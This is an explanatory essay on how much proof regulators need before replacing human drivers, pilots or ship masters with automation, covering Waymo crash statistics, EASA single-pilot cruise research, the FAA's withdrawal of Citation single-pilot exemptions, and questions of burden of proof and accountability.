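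If the model is right, the robotaxi hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy than a human driver would have, which is a real advantage of reacting quickly. But the model covers only what happens after the child appears, so it can't be used to decide whether 17 mph was too fast to begin with. That is a question of judgement, and a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed to 10 mph.

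### Company data, remote help and untested roads

Waymo supplies both its crash reports and its mileage, so critics reasonably ask whether the figures can be trusted. Federal rules require the crash reports, and NHTSA can take action if a company leaves something out. For example, NHTSA found that Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had not fully reported a 2023 crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

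Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, and the institute relied on those figures too. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human benchmark. Insurance claims also come from people outside the company, who have good reason to file them, although Waymo helped with that study as well. The institute is not wholly separate from Waymo either, since Teoh and Kidd have written research guidelines with Waymo's staff. These limitations do not make the large reduction doubtful, but an official record of mileage would be better, and Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring one.

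Another objection is that the cars aren't really driverless if people help them remotely. Waymo says outside auditors have confirmed that its remote assistance follows industry practice and that the cars are autonomous. This dispute hardly affects the crash comparison, because the figures cover the whole service, including any mistakes its remote staff make. But the figures don't show how safe the software would be without those staff, who may be averting crashes that nobody counts, just as pilots do.

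Crash data also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as the robotaxis' habit of passing stopped school buses.

The figures don't show how the robotaxis perform in snow, because none of the cities gets much of it, and Waymo has too few freeway miles to report them separately. Freeways can present new problems. TechSpot notes that Waymo has recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. The comparison is imperfect even on city streets, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones. If the robotaxis do more of their driving on slow streets, that would make their crashes fewer or milder.

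A benchmark that ignores the time of day could be unfair to Waymo, because human crash rates are higher late at night and a taxi service may well be busy after dark. TechSpot calls it unexpected that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. This doesn't mean the cars are worse at night, since nobody knows how much of their driving was after dark.

### Other companies, ships and airliners

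Insurers have to decide how far a record from one city applies in another. Jang's insurance paper gives a standard way to do it, in which the weight on a city's own record is

*weight = Nτ² ÷ (Nτ² + 1)*

Here *N* is the number of crashes in the city and τ measures how much cities differ from one another. If they typically differ by about 10%, τ is 0.1, and a city needs 100 crashes before its own record counts as much as the average of the other cities. For a city where the cars have never driven, *N* is zero and the estimate comes entirely from the other cities. That is reasonable only if the new city resembles them, and Boston in winter, for example, doesn't much resemble Phoenix. Jang adds that every software update changes the driver, so even a good record in the same city describes a slightly different driver from the current one.

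Waymo's results show that a driverless car can be safer than the average driver on these streets, but other companies' cars are different and may not be. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes in the institute's study, and without their mileage nobody can say whether that was good or bad.

Ships and airliners differ even more from robotaxis. When a robotaxi's software can't handle a situation, the car can usually stop and signal for help. A ship that stops may drift onto rocks, and an airliner can't stop in flight. Waymo's human benchmark includes teenagers and drunk drivers, whereas an automated airliner would have to match two trained pilots who already have an autopilot.

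Airliners also crash too rarely for a direct comparison to be practical. Holbrook uses one fatal accident per ten million flights as an illustration, and at that rate the same formula requires 30 million flights without a fatal accident. In the decade he studied, the world's jets took more than a year to make that many departures, so a trial fleet could not produce the evidence before airlines had to decide whether to remove their pilots.

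## Who has to prove what before a human is removed

Regulators can't wait for pilotless airliners to build up a crash record like Waymo's, so they have to judge them on incomplete evidence. Their decision depends partly on how safe the machine has to be, and on whether its makers have to prove that it is safe or its critics have to prove that it isn't. Regulators can't determine either from accident statistics.

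### Three standards of safety

Aviation regulators use the test of an *equivalent level of safety*, which means that a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the existing operation with its crew, equipment and procedures. *Better than the average human* compares the machine with everyone who does the job now, including people who are drunk, tired or bad at it. Waymo uses this standard in its published crash figures.

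The standard *as good as a careful and competent human* leaves those people out. The UK adopted it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles that hold self-driving vehicles to at least the level of careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall. The wording resembles ordinary driving law, under which motorists drive carelessly if they fall below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's conduct in one incident, so it's not obvious how to turn it into a crash rate.

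An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A driverless minibus has had 12 injury crashes in 40 million miles, or 30 per 100 million. The table compares it with four groups of human drivers on the same roads. The last column gives the chance of a result at least this good, or at least this bad, if the minibus were exactly as safe as that group.

| Human drivers | Crashes per 100 million miles | Expected in 40 million miles | Chance of the minibus's result |
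|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 | 16 | 19% (12 or fewer) |
| Careful and competent | 20 | 8 | 11% (12 or more) |
| A night taxi firm's tired drivers | 50 | 20 | 4% (12 or fewer) |
| An airport shuttle's trained drivers | 10 | 4 | 0.1% (12 or more) |

At face value, the minibus is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. It offers an equivalent level of safety if it replaces the taxi firm, but not if it replaces the shuttle. The company could truthfully advertise it as safer than human drivers, and the airport could still be right to refuse to use it.

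With only 12 crashes, chance could explain the first two results. A company that had to prove its minibus better than the average driver would fail, because a machine that was no better would do this well about one time in five. A critic who had to prove it worse than a careful driver would fail too. So even if they agreed on every figure, the minibus would stay off the road if the company had to provide the proof and stay on it if the critic did. If the crash rate stayed the same over 400 million miles, there would no longer be serious reason to worry that the minibus was no better than average.

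### One pilot awake, one asleep

The burden of proof matters even more for airliners. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA is considering whether to let a pilot fly a large airliner alone during part of the cruise, if that is at least as safe as flying with two.

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess the risks of having one pilot fly for up to two and a half hours while the other rests. At present a pilot may nap for at most 45 minutes while a colleague flies. For *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They then worked out what would change in about 25 situations,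 from a routine radio call to a fire, if the second pilot were asleep.

The most obvious danger is that the pilot who is awake falls ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flying with one pilot throughout, gives American figures from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 pilots became incapacitated and 32 people died, all on aircraft with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 such cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. But the single-pilot aircraft of the 1980s had far less automation than aircraft have today, and some light aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses.

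Aviation doctors use a rule of thumb, the 1% rule, that shows how much airlines rely on the second pilot. It allows a pilot to fly with a 1% chance a year of sudden incapacitation, which is about one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of a typical flight is close enough to the ground for a collapse to be immediately dangerous. If the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one of every 100 such cases, the risk of an accident per flight hour is

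*1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000*

If nobody could take over near the ground, the risk would be 100 times higher. If nobody could take over in cruise either, every collapse would end in a crash and the risk would be 1,000 times higher. A machine that replaced the second pilot for the whole flight would therefore need to save the aircraft at least 99 times out of 100 near the ground and practically every time in cruise. Cruise is easier, since the autopilot can usually keep the aircraft flying while somebody wakes the other pilot, much as it did on the Lufthansa flight over Spain.

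But the machine must first detect that the pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras that track a pilot's eyelids may struggle with sunglasses or changing light, and a system that monitors for strange inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is slow, and most cargo flights have no cabin crew.

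Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common than collapse. In the pilots' survey, respondents reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure is rough, because the survey didn't define the term and many of the cases were probably tiredness. It may also be too low, because it leaves out cases the respondents didn't notice.

### Tired pilots and missing cross-checks

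Flying alone at night is tiring. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Meanwhile, the other pilot gets more rest than on a normal flight, so the crew might be fresher for the landing, but the researchers couldn't say whether it would be.

A pilot who has just woken is not much use at first, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows sleep, can last up to 35 minutes. Under the trial procedure, the woken pilot therefore had to wait before taking part, and most pilots found this hard to follow when something had gone wrong. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial, and it seemed especially unrealistic for a captain. Some emergencies don't leave time to recover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the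 resting pilot must wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask almost at once.

Some results were more favorable to the idea. Pilots rated their workload during the solo cruise as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as on a normal flight. However, the experiment had few participants, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a pilot would perform after being woken by the fire alarm.

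While one pilot sleeps, nobody checks the other's decisions either. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, which the other pilot helped correct after returning to the cockpit. One mistake isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and two pilots can agree on the wrong airport. But Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking for such decisions. A computer can more easily check whether the airport a pilot enters is valid than whether it suits the patient and the weather.

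The pilot flying would also have to stay strapped in for the whole solo period, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. Needing the toilet is less serious than a heart attack, but it would come up on far more flights.

### Why "not demonstrated" doesn't mean dangerous

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. EASA accepts this, but only for current cockpits and "within the limits of the research".

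The study's limits were considerable. Manufacturers had said that new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help the crew handle failures, but they gave the researchers no details of how these systems worked, so the researchers could hardly count on them. The study gives good reasons not to introduce one-pilot cruise with today's cockpits, but it doesn't show that one-pilot cruise would cause more accidents with better ones.

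The test also allows some trade-offs, because EASA wants the overall level of safety to be equivalent. A new aircraft that was slightly worse at detecting illness might still pass if it were much better at something else. The researchers found situations in which they could not demonstrate equivalence, but they didn't add up the gains and losses over a whole flight, and probably couldn't have with so little information about the new systems.

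EASA now plans to have manufacturers develop a "smart cockpit" and test it with both pilots present. This seems a sensible way to gather evidence while keeping the second pilot as a safeguard. If a camera indicates that a pilot is drowsy, for example, the other pilot can check whether it's right. But with both pilots present, such flights can't show how well a pilot copes after two hours alone.

Flying with only one pilot from take-off to landing would be harder to justify. According to the companion report, because the only pilot might collapse at any moment, the aircraft must be able to fly, choose an airport and land without help. An airline would therefore have to prove almost as much to remove one pilot as to remove both. The remaining pilot would mostly watch an aircraft that could fly itself and make decisions nobody had foreseen, a job that depends heavily on skills that fade without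 practice.

### What manufacturers and pilots want

Manufacturers approached EASA first. They argue that pilots of modern airliners already have little to do in cruise, and that new systems and training could make up for having one fewer. According to Rutten and colleagues, Airbus's design aims include detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, helping the pilot handle failures and allowing safe toilet breaks. These are the right problems to solve, and most of the solutions would also be useful with two pilots.

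The commercial attraction is that airlines could put fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which now often need extra ones so that the crew can take turns to rest. The final report predicts no economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and it reports no sign that they will. Without that change, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and save little. They may therefore ask for longer hours later, which would need a separate safety case.

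Pilots' unions say, as IFALPA told the UN's aviation agency, that a second pilot provides help and checking that no machine can match. Pilots who answered the survey also worried about loneliness, boredom and an impossible workload during take-off and landing. The study supports much of this, especially on cross-checking. But unions have jobs to protect, and they benefit if a machine must match a good second pilot at every task. No real crew would pass that test, because second pilots are sometimes tired, inexperienced or reluctant to contradict the captain.

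The manufacturers and the unions both have an interest in the outcome, but only the manufacturers know what their new systems can do, and the unions can't test a cockpit they haven't seen. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, who can reduce it by publishing their test results.

### When the regulator changed its mind

Some older Cessna Citation business jets are certified to fly only with two pilots, but since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. The agency withdrew those exemptions in late September 2026. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*, puts the number of aircraft affected at roughly 1,250.

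FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons:

- *Broken conditions.* A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training on the wrong kind of device and improper checks of pilots, some with falsified records. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or couldn't extend it, either because they had broken the conditions or because they hadn't answered the agency's questions.
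- *Accidents.* Over 18 years, these jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft when one pilot flew them as lighter Citations that the FAA had approved for one pilot.
- *Poor oversight.* The training providers held the exemptions but had nothing to do with the flights. If a provider lost its exemption, a pilot it had trained might never hear about it and carry on flying alone.

The notice also mentions two fatal accidents. One killed six people aboard near San Diego in May 2025, and the FAA says the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. The other killed seven at Statesville, North Carolina, that December, according to AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*. Investigators had not determined the cause of either, so the accidents are not yet much evidence about flying alone.

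The accident comparison can't show what a second pilot adds, because both groups of aircraft had one pilot. To measure that, the FAA would need to compare the older Citations flown by one pilot with the same models flown by two. The lighter group also includes newer jets with cockpits designed for one person, so the result might support the manufacturers' claim that a suitable cockpit can make flying alone safer.

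Counting accidents per aircraft is also a problem because it ignores how much each group flew. If the older jets flew twice as many hours a year as the lighter ones, the two groups would have the same accident rate per hour, but if the older jets flew two-thirds as many, their rate would be three times as high. AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two operators' groups asked for a 90-day pause and complained that the FAA had not released its data. The complaint is fair because nobody outside the agency can check the comparison without the data.

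Even so, the FAA may have been right to act. By law it can grant an exemption only if safety stays equivalent or doesn't suffer, so it didn't have to prove that flying alone was dangerous. In 1984 it had approved the first exemption partly because no data specifically showed that safety would be worse. But in 2026, with the evidence in doubt, it ended the exemptions because it no longer believed they provided equivalent safety.

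AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, later conceded that the decision looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data. He is open to restoring single-pilot flying through extra training or approved changes to the aircraft, if operators can show equivalent safety. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that the policy has not changed so far.

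The long history of light jets with one pilot is also weak evidence about airliners. Regulators accept a lower standard for small aircraft, partly because fewer people die in a crash. An airline that wanted to fly with one pilot would have to meet the higher standard for airliners.

### An attack in the cockpit

On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai airliner from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe, according to investigators in the United Arab Emirates. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) reports that the captain managed to open the cockpit door, and that passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot. More than 170 people were aboard. Other flydubai crew members travelling on the flight took over, diverted to Tabuk in Saudi Arabia and landed safely, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai says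 working with Israeli authorities to resume Dubai-Tel Aviv flights* (2026).

According to Pavithran's *flydubai incident* (2026), the investigators allege a plan to seize the aircraft and target Ben Gurion Airport, but they have not revealed a motive. In the first days, an official told reporters that the possibilities ranged from terrorism to mental illness, according to The Irish Times' *Flydubai flight* (2026). In late November, the airline said that the authorities still had facts to establish.

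If the allegations are right, this was neither an error nor a lack of skill, so better training would not have made the co-pilot less dangerous, and a count of pilots' mistakes would not include the event. People who want fewer pilots can point out that a pilot was the threat, but their opponents can reply that pilots also saved the aircraft.

If each pilot has the same tiny chance of attacking, a crew of two is twice as likely to include an attacker as a crew of one. Two pilots are safer in this respect only if the people around the attacker stop more than half of all attacks. Leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise could be the worst arrangement, because each pilot would take a turn alone. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

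EASA says any future single-pilot cockpit will need protection against security threats. A computer that prevented a pilot from flying into a mountain would help. But to stop a hostile pilot, it would need the power to overrule a good one, and somebody might try to attack the computer instead. Taking people out of the cockpit would remove the risk of a hostile pilot but make other kinds of attacker more important. Rutten and colleagues note that people already jam and falsify the satellite signals that aircraft use to navigate.

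### Rules for aviation AI and autonomous ships

Regulators are still working out what evidence to require for automated systems. EASA divides AI systems into those that assist a person, those that work with a person as a team, and those that act largely on their own. Its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, published for consultation in November 2025, covers the first two kinds but not the most autonomous systems, so it offers no route to approval for a learning system that would replace a pilot.

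In 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, agreed a plan that called for a voluntary code on autonomous ships in May 2026, a period of gathering experience, and a mandatory code by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032. A voluntary code lets governments and shipowners learn from real voyages before the rules bind everyone. The risk is that the most careful companies will follow it and supply most of the experience, while the mandatory code will also have to work for less careful ones.

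### The cost of waiting

Demanding strong proof does harm if the machine is already safer. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and found that releasing the cars early saved more lives in nearly all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands over a few decades.

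If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, replacing them all at once with cars that are 10% safer would save 4,000 lives a year. Waiting ten years for a nearly perfect car instead would mean 40,000 more deaths. People tend to overlook these deaths because human drivers cause them, and nobody blames the regulator who refused to allow the safer cars.

One objection is that early release might delay the better car. Suppose the perfected car would save 36,000 lives a year, but a few terrible crashes by the early model frighten the public and delay the perfected car's release by two years. The early model would still save 4,000 lives a year during the delay, so the delay would lead to 32,000 more deaths a year, or 64,000 in total, which is more than the 40,000 lives that early release saved. Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is. But if the cars improve faster in real traffic than in tests,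 early release would bring the better car sooner.

It is also very hard to know that a car is 10% safer. If a fleet of average drivers would cause *E* deaths over some distance, the safer cars would cause 0.1*E* fewer, while the number of deaths varies by chance by about √*E*. To have even a 50% chance of showing the improvement with 95% confidence, the cars must drive far enough that

*0.1E = 1.645 × √E, so E ≈ 271*

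At the American death rate, that takes about 23 billion miles, or roughly a century of driving at Waymo's present pace. A regulator can't wait that long, so the 10% rule would have to rely on injury data, simulations or the company's own claims. It would take far fewer miles to test a car with 80% fewer injury crashes, which is closer to what Waymo reports.

Some people also object that automation may save one group of people and kill another. If driverless cars saved drunk drivers but killed more children on pavements, not everyone would accept them just because total deaths fell. This is a reason to look at who dies as well as how many, but only a large shift in risk would justify several thousand extra deaths a year.

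The argument is much weaker in aviation. At one fatal accident per ten million flights, the world's jets would have two or three a year. Automated airliners that were 10% safer would prevent about one every four years. If they turned out to be ten times as dangerous as today's, they would add more than 20 a year. Because the possible gain is so much smaller than the possible loss, it makes sense for regulators to demand stronger proof from Airbus than from a robotaxi company.

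### Someone has to answer for it

A different argument for keeping a human operator is that somebody must be answerable when things go wrong. A pilot, unlike a computer, can explain a decision, lose a licence or go to prison. On this view, it could be wrong to remove the operator even if the machine had fewer accidents, because the victims would have nobody to hold responsible.

The law can hold a company responsible in place of a human operator. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a company is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information. Holding the company responsible may do more for safety than prosecuting a driver, since the company can correct every car it has sold. But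 a large company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and victims may find it harder to win a case against its lawyers than against a motorist.

Keeping a human can also make someone appear responsible for a machine they barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator, who had not been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. It's hard to call her blameless, but Uber had removed some of the car's safeguards.

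The IMO's working groups tried to avoid this when they agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. They also accepted that one master might be responsible for several ships at once under certain conditions. That could work for three ships on a calm day, but if two of them got into trouble at the same time, the master might have time to save only one and would still be legally responsible for both.

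Accountability can also affect the accident rate. The Citation exemptions went to training providers who had no part in the flights, and the FAA lost track of who was flying alone and whether they were allowed to. The FAA could have fixed much of this by making each exemption holder responsible for the pilots who relied on the exemption, without requiring a second pilot in every cockpit.
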